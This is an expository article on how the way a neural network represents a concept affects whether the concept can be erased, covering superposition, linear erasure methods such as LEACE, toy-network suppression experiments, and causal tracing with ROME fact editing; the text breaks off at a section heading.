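# How the Representation of a Concept Affects Whether It Can Be Removed from a Neural Network

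## Concepts, representations and what counts as removal

Concept erasure means changing a trained neural network so that it stops producing something it learned. The concept may be a single fact, a subject area such as biology, a person, an object or a painter's style. In language models, the practice is mostly called unlearning. *Position* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026) traces the demand for it to privacy law, copyright and licensing disputes, and safety policy.

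When people try to remove concepts from a neural network, some stay removed, but others come back when a user rewords the question or someone trains the model a little further. Sometimes the network also loses a related ability. Researchers who study the internal workings of networks have long suspected that the outcome depends on how the network represents the concept. Testing this requires terms for what happens inside a network and for what counts as removal.

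### Activations, weights and directions

A neural network is a stack of layers. Each layer receives a list of numbers, multiplies them by its weights, adds up the products and passes a new list to the next layer. Training fixes the weights, but the lists, called activations, vary with the input. Suppose a layer has two units, one with weights 3 and 2 and the other with weights 1 and −1. If it receives the numbers (1, 2), its activations are 3×1 + 2×2 = 7 and 1×1 − 1×2 = −1, or (7, −1) as a point in a plane. Activations in real layers have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, but the geometry is the same.

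Suppose that activity in this layer varies with the presence of a dog along the direction (0.8, 0.6). We can measure how strongly the activity (7, −1) represents a dog by multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results: 0.8×7 + 0.6×(−1) = 5. Neither unit gives this value alone. The dog component is 5 × (0.8, 0.6) = (4, 3). Subtracting it from (7, −1) leaves (3, −4), for which the same calculation gives zero, so the dog component has been removed and whatever (3, −4) represented remains.

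The idea that networks represent features as directions is a well-supported hypothesis. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) splits it into two claims, that activations break down into features that can be understood separately and that each feature corresponds to a direction. The best-known evidence it cites comes from word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives a vector close to the one for "queen". An everyday concept may correspond to one feature or to many.

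### Language models and image generators

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector for each one, which researchers call the residual stream. In each layer, attention heads add information from earlier tokens to this vector, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small two-step network, adds an output computed from the current token's vector alone. The model uses the final vector to compute a probability for each possible next token. The vector at any depth is therefore the starting vector plus the outputs of all earlier components. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, treats this sum as the basis for attributing parts of a computation to individual components. The same structure complicates erasure, because many components in many layers can each add a little along the same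 direction.

A text-to-image diffusion model starts from random noise and removes noise step by step until a picture is left. *What the DAAM* (2022) describes the usual parts: a text encoder that turns the prompt into vectors, a denoiser that cleans up a compressed version of the image, and a decoder that expands the result into pixels. The prompt enters the denoiser through cross-attention. In the design that *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021) introduced, each position in the unfinished image supplies a query Q, each prompt token supplies a key K and a value V, and the layer computes softmax(QKᵀ/√d)·V, where d is the dimension of the query and key vectors. Each position thus receives a mixture of the values, weighted towards those whose keys best match its query. Stable Diffusion, the openly released generator built on this design, has about 860 million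 parameters in its denoiser and 123 million in its text encoder, according to *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026). An unwanted concept could be represented in any of these places: the encoding of the word, the cross-attention layers, or the rest of the denoiser.

### Superposition

A layer with a thousand dimensions can have at most a thousand directions at right angles to each other, just as a plane can have at most two. Text and images probably have far more useful features than that. Superposition means storing more features than there are dimensions, so some of their directions overlap.

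Elhage and colleagues produced superposition in tiny networks trained to compress artificial features through a narrow layer and then reconstruct them. With five features and a two-dimensional layer, the result depended on how often the features occurred. When every feature was always present, the network represented the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each was absent 80 per cent of the time, it represented four, in two pairs whose members pointed in opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it represented all five, spread out like the corners of a pentagon. Features packed in this way interfere with each other, and in a regular pentagon a feature at full strength also registers at about 0.31 on each neighbour's direction.

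Training settles on such an arrangement because rare features seldom occur together. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest case, in which two features, each present with probability p, share a single number, h = f₁ − f₂. A positive h signals the first feature and a negative h the second. A decoder that replaces negative values with zero (a ReLU) makes an error only when both features occur together and cancel out, which happens with probability p². At p = 0.05, the total expected error is 2p² = 0.005. A layer that stored one feature perfectly and ignored the other would have an expected error of 0.05, ten times as much.

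A decoder that can only scale and shift h explains at most half of the variation in either feature, however rare the features are, while the ReLU decoder explains about 95 per cent at p = 0.05.

It is less clear how far this applies to large models, and Elhage and colleagues were themselves unsure what would generalise. Neurons that respond to several unrelated things are the usual sign of superposition, but Shi and colleagues point out that they also appear when features have perpendicular directions that do not line up with individual neurons. One point in favour of the superposition hypothesis is that the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with dimension, so a wide layer could hold a great many features with little overlap between any two.

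### Location, spread and entanglement

Discussions of erasure often conflate three properties of a representation: its location in the network, its spread (how many components or directions carry it), and its entanglement (how much it shares with other concepts). In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) separate location from entanglement and note that only location had been tested in a rigorous controlled experiment before theirs.

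The properties can come apart completely. Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, trained the personal details of invented people into language models, dividing the people into six groups. Each group's details could change only its own 5 per cent of the eligible weights, picked at random from all but the last two layers, and no weight belonged to two groups. A map of where one group's phone numbers are stored would show a thin dust over nearly the whole network. Yet that group shares none of its assigned weights with any other group. (Ordinary text updated all the weights, so the separation holds between groups only.)

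*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) describes a tidier version, which reserves part of every layer for one subject during training. Wybitul and colleagues used the same technique on a 16-layer model. In each layer, biology articles could change only one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 MLP units. Most other articles could also change those weights. If only biology articles had been able to change them, biology would have been present in every layer without sharing trained weights with anything else.

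Conversely, a concept can have a compact representation and still not be separately removable by a linear edit. In *Hidden, Not Deleted*, Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) built small networks in which two features, A and B, point in opposite directions along one axis. B takes up a single direction, the most compact representation possible, but a linear edit that deletes B also deletes A because they share that axis. A precisely located concept may also occupy more than one direction. Shi and colleagues review evidence that GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, arranges the days of the week in a circle, which requires two dimensions.

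The word "distributed" adds to the confusion. Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, argues that it covers two competing strategies, and borrows an example about neurons that encode coloured shapes. With four colours and four shapes, a network could use one neuron per colour and one per shape, eight in all, and activate two at a time, which Olah calls composition. It could also assign each of the 16 combinations an arbitrary on-off pattern over four neurons, which is the densest form of superposition. Under composition, silencing the "green" neuron removes green without affecting squares, but in the dense code no neuron or simple sum of neurons represents green.

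### Tools for looking inside

Causal tracing is a way to find which activations carry a fact. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) ran a model three times on prompts about facts, such as which city the Space Needle is in. In the first run, they saved every activation. In the second, they added random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle", which tended to make the model lose the answer. In the third, they kept the noise but restored one saved activation, at one layer and one token. The resulting rise in the probability of "Seattle" measures how much that activation contributes.

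A probe is a separately trained classifier that predicts from the activations whether a concept is present. Its success shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the network uses it. Failure shows even less if the probe is linear, because the information may still be there in a form that a linear probe can't detect. In the example of two features sharing one number, a linear probe misses half of the information, while a slightly more flexible decoder recovers almost all of it.

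Both of these methods need a concept named in advance, but a sparse autoencoder does not. It is a second network, trained to rewrite each activation vector as the sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, in the hope that each direction stands for one feature. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) used one to extract many interpretable features from a one-layer transformer. However, the dictionary also depends on the training objective. Shi and colleagues collect cases in which a larger dictionary splits one feature into several simply because the objective rewards the split.

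### Steering, editing and erasure

The dog example shows how the main interventions differ. Steering subtracts (4, 3) while the network runs, which leaves the weights unchanged, so anyone who holds them can run the network without the subtraction. Erasure can be built into the weights by changing the first unit's weights to 0.6 and 1.2 and the second's to −0.8 and −1.6. The input (1, 2) then produces (3, −4), as it does with steering, and the dog reading is zero for every input. Editing also changes weights, but it replaces what it removes. After one of Meng and colleagues' edits, for example, the model gives Paris as the Space Needle's location.

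Yoon and colleagues want to reserve the term "machine unlearning" for a narrower achievement, producing a model that is at least approximately indistinguishable from one retrained without the data in question. They would use separate names for suppressing an answer, overwriting it and training the model to refuse. Their standard defines success exactly, but it requires a definite set of training texts to delete, and requests to remove dangerous knowledge or a public figure rarely come with one. It also requires comparison with a retrained model, when the reason for erasing is to avoid the expense of retraining. Most experiments therefore rely on weaker tests.

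### Four tests of removal

The most lenient test asks the model for the concept by name and checks whether it appears in the output. According to Yoon and colleagues, most language-model benchmarks use some form of this test, and a model that refuses every question passes. A lower score isn't always better, because a model never trained on the data would still get some answers partly right.

Stopping a model from producing the targeted content is harder when prompts are indirect. A tester might paraphrase a question, switch language, embed it in another question or use a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's restrictions. Yoon and colleagues report that such variations often recover supposedly removed content.

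Probes examine a model's internal activations instead of its output. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, give a mathematical reason to use them. A language model converts token scores into probabilities that depend only on the differences between the scores. If moving along some direction in the last hidden layer raises every score equally, the output does not change, and the information along that direction stays intact. They also found a gap between output and internal information in practice. When asked for the year of a party described in a news article, one treated model answered 2004, but a probe on one of its later layers produced the correct year, 2005. Results also depend on the type of probe. RMU, a method that scrambles internal activations on the unwanted material, had done well against linear probes but leaked heavily when Reisizadeh and colleagues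 trained probes that generate text. Samanta and colleagues accordingly warn that a probe's failure to find information does not prove that the information is gone.

The strictest test of removal is further training. Reisizadeh and colleagues measured how closely a model could continue news articles it had memorised. One erasure method lowered the score from 56.3 to 0.0, but fine-tuning on a small part of the erased material raised it to 39.5. Some recovery is unavoidable because any capable network can learn a subject from enough text, so the fair comparison is with a model that never had the knowledge. Shilov and colleagues trained models on Wikipedia without its biology articles, and these models needed between 85 and 92 million tokens of biology text to match an ordinary model's performance on the subject. An erased model that needs much less text to catch up probably retained some of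 the knowledge.

*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, proposes similar levels of removal: the behaviour is suppressed, the representations are weakened, or the information is absent from both behaviour and representations. The levels are ordered by practical difficulty, and passing a higher test does not logically guarantee passing a lower one. Removal is "durable" if it survives indirect prompts, probing and further training.

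A network with every weight set to zero would pass the first three tests and relearn the concept no faster than a new network. Each result therefore also needs a measure of collateral damage, the loss of concepts that were meant to stay. Subjects close to the removed one are the hardest to protect, such as medicine and chemistry when removing biology.

The property of a representation that predicts which tests an erased model will pass, and with how much collateral damage, may differ from one erasure method to another. *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* (2025) scores facts by how strongly they connect to other facts in a language model. Before erasure, better-connected facts were easier to recall, with average correlations between 0.39 and 0.51. After a method that overrides the model's answers, the correlation stayed positive but fell to between 0.16 and 0.33. After gradient ascent, which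 runs training in reverse on the unwanted text, the correlation became negative, and the best-connected facts were the least likely to survive. The paper attributes this to gradient ascent changing shared weights once for each fact that uses them. If that is right, the same entanglement can protect a fact from one method and make it more vulnerable to another, so comparing representations is informative only when the method stays fixed.

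## What can be removed when two concepts share a direction

The dog example in the previous section used the simplest kind of erasure, which finds the direction that carries a concept and subtracts it. Because this edit is linear, mathematicians can prove what it hides and how it affects a second concept that uses part of the same direction. The proofs don't cover erasure methods that train the network's weights. To study training, researchers have used networks so small that they know where every feature is.

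### What linear erasure guarantees

Removing a direction requires finding it first. In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) trained a linear classifier to predict the concept, removed the direction it relied on, trained a new classifier on what remained, and repeated this until new classifiers did no better than guessing. They tested this method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), on gender in GloVe, a widely used set of word vectors. At first, a linear classifier separated the most male-associated words from the most female-associated ones perfectly. Accuracy fell to 54.4 per cent after ten rounds and to 49.3 per cent, about what guessing gives, after 35. Removing ten directions that people had chosen by hand, such as the difference between "he" and "she", only reduced accuracy to 80.7 per cent.

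Ravfogel and colleagues concluded that dozens to hundreds of directions carry gender in these vectors, but that number reflects INLP as much as the vectors. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) achieved comparable protection against linear classifiers with a single projection, and it disturbed the rest of the space less than 35 rounds of INLP did. A count of directions therefore means little without the test used to count them.

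Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) showed in *LEACE* that no linear classifier can predict a concept's label from activations better than a constant guess if and only if every activation coordinate has zero covariance with that label. For a concept that is either present or absent, this means that the average activation is the same with the concept as without it.

One half of the proof shows that if two groups have the same average vector, no linear classifier can have a lower expected loss than a constant guess. This holds for convex losses, the usual kind in training classifiers. A linear classifier's average score for a group equals its score at the group's average vector, so both groups have the same average score. Under a convex loss, replacing each member's score with the group's average never increases the expected loss. Every member of both groups then has the same score,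 so a constant guess does at least as well as the original classifier.

It is therefore enough to remove the difference between the two averages, which is a single direction. LEACE does so with the smallest possible mean squared change to the activations. It first rescales them so that they vary equally in all directions (whitening), then removes the direction that correlates with the label, then reverses the rescaling:

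r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

Here μ is the average activation, W whitens the activations, W⁺ reverses the whitening, and P projects onto the directions that correlate with the label. In BERT, an early language model from Google, Belrose and colleagues used LEACE to erase 18 part-of-speech labels by removing 17 dimensions. INLP removed 360 dimensions, and a linear classifier could still predict the labels better than chance.

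A small example shows what the whitening is for. Let x₁ and the concept z each be +1 or −1, independently, and let x₂ = x₁ + z. Only x₂ carries information about z. Setting x₂ to zero hides z, with a mean squared change of 2. But x₁ predicts part of x₂, so LEACE sets x₂ equal to x₁, which hides z just as well with a mean squared change of only 1. Setting x₂ to zero is an orthogonal projection, which removes a component and leaves everything at right angles to it unchanged. LEACE's edit is an oblique projection, which uses the remaining activity to fill in part of what it removed.

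### Why a nonlinear probe can still succeed

Suppose activity along some axis is 0 when a concept is absent, and +1 or −1, equally often, when it is present. The average is 0 in both cases, so LEACE removes nothing, but a probe that can compute an absolute value still detects the concept every time.

Similarly, after INLP had reduced the linear classifier to chance on the GloVe vectors, a network with one hidden layer still recovered gender with 85.0 per cent accuracy. A support vector machine with a radial kernel, which is also nonlinear, did no better than chance on the same vectors. *MANCE* (Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar, 2026) points to one likely source of such leaks. LEACE equalises the two groups' average activations, but the groups can still differ in how their activations spread out and correlate.

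The guarantee also depends on how one measures a classifier's performance. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that a linear score can still be useful for ranking inputs when its averages with and without the concept are equal. For example, a score could always be 0 for inputs without the concept, while for inputs with it the score is 1 nine times out of ten and −9 otherwise. Both averages are 0, but an input with the concept outranks one without it 90 per cent of the time.

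No possible probe can recover a concept if the activations carry no information about it, which is how *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) defines perfect erasure. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) proves that perfect erasure can preserve all other information. Its method trains an encoder whose output must be independent of the concept, and a decoder that must rebuild the original activations from that output and the concept's label. If both conditions hold perfectly, only the concept is lost. The proof assumes that the content worth keeping is independent of the concept. If someone's profession partly reveals their gender, no method can preserve all the information about profession and erase all the information about gender.

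How much useful information a nonlinear eraser destroys in practice seems to depend on the representation. In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) tracked this loss as erasure progressed. Their method preserved more useful information in more capable language models, whose representations they describe as better disentangled. Belrose and colleagues doubt that nonlinear erasure has a general solution, because a network could in principle store a concept in encrypted form.

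### The price of keeping a second concept

Suppose that the layer in the dog example represents wolves along the direction (1, 0). The dog direction is (0.8, 0.6), so the cosine between them is 0.8. The dog component of a pure wolf vector (1, 0) is therefore 0.8 × (0.8, 0.6), and subtracting it leaves (0.36, −0.48). This reduces the wolf vector's squared length from 1 to 0.36, even though the edit was meant to remove only the dog concept.

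The same calculation works for any two concepts A and B. Let u be the direction of A, which we want to keep, and v the direction of B, which we want to remove. Both have length 1, and the cosine of the angle between them is ρ. Orthogonal removal turns u into u − ρv, whose squared length is 1 − 2ρ² + ρ² = 1 − ρ².

An oblique map can preserve all of A. In the example, the map that sends (x, y) to (x − 4y/3, 0) sends the dog direction to zero and leaves the wolf direction unchanged. But it also sends (0.6, −0.8), a vector of length 1, to a vector of length 1.67 along the wolf direction, so any other concept or noise in that part of the space is enlarged and becomes indistinguishable from wolf.

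Samanta and colleagues prove that every such linear map has this problem. First split A's direction into the part it shares with B and the part it doesn't:

u = ρv + √(1 − ρ²) s

where s has length 1 and is at right angles to v. If a map P sends v to zero, the shared part disappears and Pu = √(1 − ρ²) Ps. If P also has to leave u unchanged, then Ps must equal u/√(1 − ρ²). So P stretches s, a vector of length 1, to a length of 1/√(1 − ρ²). All that remains of A is the part that B doesn't share, and the map has to magnify this part until it makes up the whole of A.

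| Cosine of A and B | Angle | Squared length of A left by orthogonal removal | Minimum amplification if A is kept exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60° | 0.75 | 1.15 |
| 0.9 | 26° | 0.19 | 2.29 |
| 0.99 | 8° | 0.02 | 7.09 |

When the cosine between the two concepts' directions is 0.5, the oblique map adds little noise. When the cosine is 0.99, the map turns noise along s that is a tenth as strong as A into noise about 0.7 times as strong as A.

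When the cosine between A and B is 1 or −1, they lie on the same line, so no linear map can remove B and keep A. When the cosine is close to either value, accepting an approximate result helps little. If A and B are unit vectors with cosine ρ, and a linear map amplifies vectors by at most a factor of K, moves A by δ and leaves a residue of B of length ε, then δ + |ρ|ε ≥ 1 − K√(1 − ρ²). At a cosine of 0.99, a map that amplifies at most twofold and removes B completely moves A by at least about 72 per cent of its length.

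Superposition makes it harder to remove one concept without changing others, even when no two concepts share an axis. In the pentagon that Elhage and colleagues found, five features share a plane. A linear map that removes one of them flattens the plane onto a line, so it can keep at most one of the other four intact. More generally, if the directions of the concepts we want to keep span the layer's whole activation space, the only linear map that preserves them all is the identity, which removes nothing.

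These limits apply to any linear edit of the activations, including steering by projection. *You Can't Have It Both Ways* (2026) derives a related bound for image concepts whose activation regions overlap.

Belrose and colleagues erased part-of-speech information from every layer of several language models and measured how well the models still predicted text. For Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, the loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte with LEACE and to 3.24 with an orthogonal method. Removing random directions instead had no visible effect. Some of the increase is inevitable because predicting the next word depends on grammar, but the gap between the two methods suggests that the orthogonal method did unnecessary damage. However, at certain layers in some models, LEACE's oblique projection made the activations grow until the outputs were no longer valid numbers, so the researchers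 had to blend in some of the orthogonal projection.

In *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025) introduced SPLICE, an oblique projection that linearly erases one concept while exactly preserving the covariance between the activations and a specified second concept. This is impossible if the two concepts coincide after whitening, which is the same obstacle as a cosine of 1. They used SPLICE to remove gender stereotypes about professions (plumbers are men) from Llama models while keeping factual gender (a waitress is a woman). In the unedited Llama 2 7B, a one-unit rise in a profession's factual score multiplied the odds of "he" over "she" by 15.71. LEACE lowered this factor to 12.14 and SPLICE raised it to 24.27, while both nearly eliminated the stereotype effect. SPLICE therefore kept the factual information but changed the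 model's behaviour. It also sometimes failed in middle layers, where the researchers note that its edits can distort the activations.

They also proved that any two projections that delete the same directions, whether orthogonal or oblique, give identical predictions once the last layer is retrained as a linear classifier without regularisation. The retrained weights can supply the same magnification as an oblique projection. An oblique projection therefore helps when the rest of the network has to stay frozen, but it adds no information about A.

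### A network with 16 labelled features

All of this is difficult to check in a large trained model because nobody has a full list of the features in realistic data, as *Sparsity, Superposition, and Forgetting* (2026) points out. Samanta and colleagues therefore made their own data. Each input is a list of 16 numbers, one per feature. A feature is present 10 per cent of the time, with a strength between 0.2 and 1, and is otherwise zero. An encoder compresses the list to four hidden values, and a decoder tries to reconstruct all 16 numbers.

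The encoder has a column of weights for each feature, and this column is the direction that the feature adds to the hidden values. For each output, the decoder takes a weighted sum of the hidden values, adds a constant called the bias and replaces negative results with zero. The experimenters gave features A and B columns of equal length and set the cosine between them. They trained 1,500 networks, 100 at each of 15 cosines from 0 to −1, and kept the encoder fixed during training.

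They then added a penalty on B's output and continued training only the decoder. This method, called readout suppression, changes how the network uses the hidden values but leaves the values themselves unchanged. The loss still included B's reconstruction error, but the penalty had 16 times as much weight, so the loss was lowest when B's output shrank to a seventeenth of its former size.

AUROC measures how well an output detects B. It is the probability that an input containing B gets a higher score than one without it, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. The next table compares four interventions on the same 30 networks, in which A and B point in opposite directions.

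| Intervention | Detection of B (AUROC) | Mean squared error on A |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.853 | 0.0203 |
| Remove B's direction orthogonally | 0.499 | 0.0457 |
| LEACE | 0.502 | 0.0440 |
| Divide B's output by 17 | 0.853 | 0.0203 |
| Train the decoder to suppress B | 0.504 | 0.0203 |

Both edits to the representation reduced detection of B to chance and more than doubled the error on A. Always outputting zero for A would give an expected error of about 0.041, so these networks had in effect lost A too. LEACE could not avoid this because A and B occur independently here, so the direction that correlates with B is B's column, which lies on the same axis as A's. LEACE's guarantee held, but it does not cover preserving A.

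Suppressing B through the decoder did not harm A, because each output has its own weights and the encoder was frozen. Dividing every score by 17 had no effect on detection, since it left their order unchanged. Training went further than this ideal solution and pushed most of B's outputs to zero. Decoder suppression looks like the best erasure in the table if judged only by the output and collateral-damage tests.

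### Restoring one bias

Samanta and colleagues restored a single number, B's bias, to its value before suppression in the 100 networks of the larger set where A and B have opposite directions. Detection of B rose from 0.505 to 0.815.

Suppose, for illustration, that B at strength 0.5 adds 0.5 to B's score before the cut-off at zero, and A at the same strength subtracts 0.5. If suppression has lowered the bias to −1.2, B's score is −0.7 when B is present and −1.7 when A is present, so the output is zero in both cases. Raising the bias to −0.1 changes these scores to 0.4 and −0.6, so only B produces a nonzero output. The two scores already differed before the bias was raised, but both were below the cut-off. In all 100 networks, B still raised its own score.

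Recovery was incomplete: at a threshold that flagged about 1 per cent of inputs without B, the restored output flagged 35.5 per cent of inputs with B. Changing the bias shifts every score by the same amount, so it cannot correct scores that are in the wrong order. Some information was also missing from the start, because the hidden values for this pair depend only on the difference between the two strengths. A at 0.3 alone and A at 0.6 with B at 0.3 produce identical hidden values, so no decoder could tell them apart.

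The researchers also tried replacing the cut-off with an absolute value, which turns the suppressed scores above into 0.7 for B and 1.7 for A. This restored B's output but did not recover the concept, because the output responded more strongly to A than to B. Its AUROC on mixed inputs was 0.159, far worse than guessing. Testing only on inputs containing B would have made this look like a success.

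B's recovery after the bias was restored hardly depended on the angle between A and B. The average AUROC was 0.811 when the two were at right angles and 0.815 when they pointed in opposite directions. So the cosine determined how much a linear edit would harm A, but it did not predict whether B would recover after readout suppression. However, B shared four dimensions with 14 other features at every setting, so the experiment never tested a B with a dimension to itself.

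The results differed in other designs. With an extra trainable layer between the encoder and the output, restoring the bias raised AUROC only from 0.509 to 0.538. With GELU, a smooth alternative to the sharp cut-off, suppression shrank B's typical output by about 95 per cent, but AUROC stayed at 0.851, so there was no lost ranking for the bias to restore. In 30 networks that learned their own encoders, suppression lowered AUROC from 0.795 to 0.540, and restoring the bias raised it to 0.658.

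Opposite directions can arise without an experimenter imposing them, particularly for features that seldom occur together. Of 1,200 separate training runs, 240 used data in which features A and B occurred independently, and the two ended up nearly opposite in 13 of those runs. In another 240, the data never contained both, and they ended up nearly opposite in 116. Preventing them from occurring together also made each a little rarer, so the experiment doesn't fully isolate the cause.

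### When the encoder can train too

The encoder was frozen in all of the suppression results so far. When Samanta and colleagues let it train at the same rate as the decoder, restoring B's bias no longer recovered B. AUROC after the restoration was 0.501, compared with 0.820 for matched networks with frozen encoders. Suppression had now changed the representation too, shrinking B's column from a length of 0.2 to 0.0023 and lowering a linear probe's score on the hidden values from 0.867 to 0.511.

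The obvious explanation is that the penalty on B's output caused this. To test it, they took the 30 networks that had already undergone suppression with a frozen encoder, unfroze the encoder, and trained three copies of each.

The first copy was trained only to reconstruct the other 15 features, but B still appeared in its inputs. B's column shrank to 0.0025 and the linear probe's score fell to 0.508, even though the loss did not include B's output. The second copy had the same loss, but B never appeared in its inputs. B's column stayed at exactly 0.2, and the probe's score fell only to 0.702, because the other features' columns had moved. The third copy was trained only on B's output, and B's column shrank slightly, to 0.176. B's representation therefore weakened mainly because of training on the outputs that were supposed to stay.

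Their explanation is interference. B occurs independently of the other features, so its contribution to the hidden values tells the decoder nothing about them and only disturbs their reconstruction. If v is B's column, σ² the variance of B's strength and n the number of outputs, the disturbance adds

(σ²/n) vᵀHv

to the loss, where H measures how strongly the retained outputs respond to movement in each direction. Gradient descent lowers this term by shrinking v, except along directions to which those outputs don't respond. The formula is exact only while the rest of the network stays fixed, which it doesn't during real training, so the experiment with three copies is the stronger evidence.

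In an ordinary network, training keeps the column despite the interference because B's output depends on it. This no longer applies once that output is suppressed. In control networks whose encoders were trained without a penalty on B, the column did not shrink on average, although the results varied widely.

Even then, a more flexible probe, built from decision trees, could still detect B. Its AUROC was 0.718 in the first set of copies and 0.722 after full suppression with a trainable encoder, down from 0.931 originally. One probable reason is that about a fifth of inputs contain none of the other 15 features (0.9¹⁵ ≈ 0.21). In those inputs, the hidden values are exactly zero unless B is present, so even a tiny contribution makes B detectable. Before suppression, the tree probe still scored 0.915 when random noise was added at a tenth of the usual size of the hidden values. After suppression,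 the same noise reduced its scores to 0.506 and 0.502, close to chance, so the remaining signal from B was faint.

### Suppressing a readout and removing a representation

A concept may disappear from a network's output because the later weights no longer use the signal for it, or because the earlier weights no longer produce that signal. The output can look the same in both cases. A small change to the later weights may bring the concept back if the earlier weights still produce the signal, but otherwise there is little signal for the later weights to use.

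When concepts A and B share a direction, a method designed to remove B while preserving A tends to suppress B's readout, which can leave B's representation largely in place. Deleting the shared direction would destroy A, while suppressing B's readout can leave A untouched. The exception is a method that can weaken B's contribution separately. The trainable encoder could do this because A and B had separate columns, but it also needed enough training. When the encoder learned at a hundredth of the decoder's rate, B's column kept 81 per cent of its length and a linear probe still scored 0.806.

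It isn't clear how far this carries over to large models, whose concepts don't come with one labelled column each. The independence of the toy network's features also matters. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) distinguishes concepts that share dimensions only to save space, such as marine biology and abstract algebra, from concepts that share them because they are related in the data. The toy network covers only the first kind. If B helps to predict A, keeping B's contribution helps the retained outputs, so the pressure that weakened it in the experiment could weaken or even reverse.

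Restoring a saved bias is also a laboratory tool and not a practical attack, since it requires a copy of the network from before suppression. The same researchers tried a version of this in a small synthetic transformer. Across 15 runs, changing the bias for token B raised B's average probability from 0.0031 to 0.0035. But raising a token's bias always raises its probability, whatever the input, so this result doesn't show that the transformer recovered the ability to predict B in the right contexts.

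## Finding where a fact is stored and editing it there

In the toy networks, the experimenters knew which weights represented each feature. In a language model trained on ordinary text, nobody knows this in advance, so anyone who wants to change a single fact must first look for where it is stored. Much of the research on this question builds on or disputes two methods that Meng and colleagues published in 2022: causal tracing, which is used to look for the fact, and ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which is used to change it.

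### Tracing one fact

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) traces the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of". In the clean run, the model gave "Seattle" a probability of 0.923, and adding noise to the four tokens of "The Space Needle" lowered this to 0.001. Repeating the restoration run for every token and layer maps where information about the answer passes through the model.

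Meng and colleagues averaged such maps over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters. Noise lowered the average probability of the correct answer from 27.0 to 8.5 per cent. Restoring the whole vector at layer 15 for the last token of the subject's name recovered 8.7 percentage points, nearly half of the loss.

They also restored only the MLP outputs. Restoring a single MLP's output made almost no difference, so they restored ten neighbouring layers at a time, which recovered up to 6.6 points at the last token of the name. Restoring attention outputs at the same token recovered only 1.6 points. Using ten layers at a time locates the effect less precisely, since a peak at layer 17 is the result of restoring layers 13 to 22.

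From this they proposed that when the model reaches the end of "Space Needle", MLPs in the middle layers add what it has learned about the Space Needle, and attention in later layers then copies this to the end of the prompt. To check the first step, they restored the clean vector in a low layer while holding the later MLP outputs at their noisy values. The restored vector lost its effect, so that effect depends on the MLPs that follow. Doing the same with the attention outputs had no comparable effect.

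The average hides exceptions. For "Windows Media Player", the decisive token was "Windows" and not the last word of the name.

### Rewriting the fact with ROME

An MLP has two weight matrices. The first converts the incoming vector into a list of unit activations, and the second, W, converts that list into the vector the layer adds to the residual stream. ROME treats the list as a key k and the output as a value v, so that W works as a store in which Wk ≈ v for many pairs at once. (These keys and values have nothing to do with those in attention.)

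Moving the Space Needle to Paris takes three steps. The first is to find its key, k\*, by running the model on 50 short random texts that end in "Space Needle" and averaging the unit activations at the last token. The second is to search for a value, v\*, that makes the model answer "Paris" when the layer outputs it at that token. A penalty keeps the model's continuations of "Space Needle is a" close to what they were, so that the tower doesn't turn into something else. The third step changes the weights:

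Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

C summarises the keys that occur in a sample of Wikipedia text. The added term is a column times a row, so the change has rank one. Multiplying Ŵ by k\* gives exactly v\* because the denominator of Λ cancels.

The edit also affects other subjects. For a subject with key k, the output moves by the fraction (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk / (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\* of the intended change. If C treated all directions alike and every key had length 1, this fraction would be the cosine of the angle between k and k\*, so a subject at a cosine of 0.1 would receive a tenth of the move to Paris. C⁻¹ reduces these side effects by turning the change away from directions that ordinary text uses heavily. As with the linear edits in the previous section, the unintended damage depends on overlap, but here the overlap is between keys.

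To test their edits, Meng and colleagues wrote CounterFact, a collection of 21,919 false statements with rewordings and questions about similar subjects. They made 7,500 edits to GPT-2 XL, one at a time. The new answer became more probable than the true one on 100.0 per cent of the edited prompts and 96.4 per cent of rewordings. For similar subjects, whose answers should not change, the true answer was more probable in 75.4 per cent of cases, compared with 78.1 per cent before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning did as well on the edited prompts, but it lowered the figure for similar subjects to 40.4 per cent.

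Edits generalised best at the last token of the subject and around layer 18, close to the peak of the average map. Meng and colleagues took this agreement as evidence that the facts were stored there.

A single ROME edit doesn't fully remove a fact. It changes what the model writes after "The Space Needle is in", but not after "The iconic landmark in Seattle is". The model stores the two statements separately, so changing both takes two edits.

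### Does tracing predict where an edit will work?

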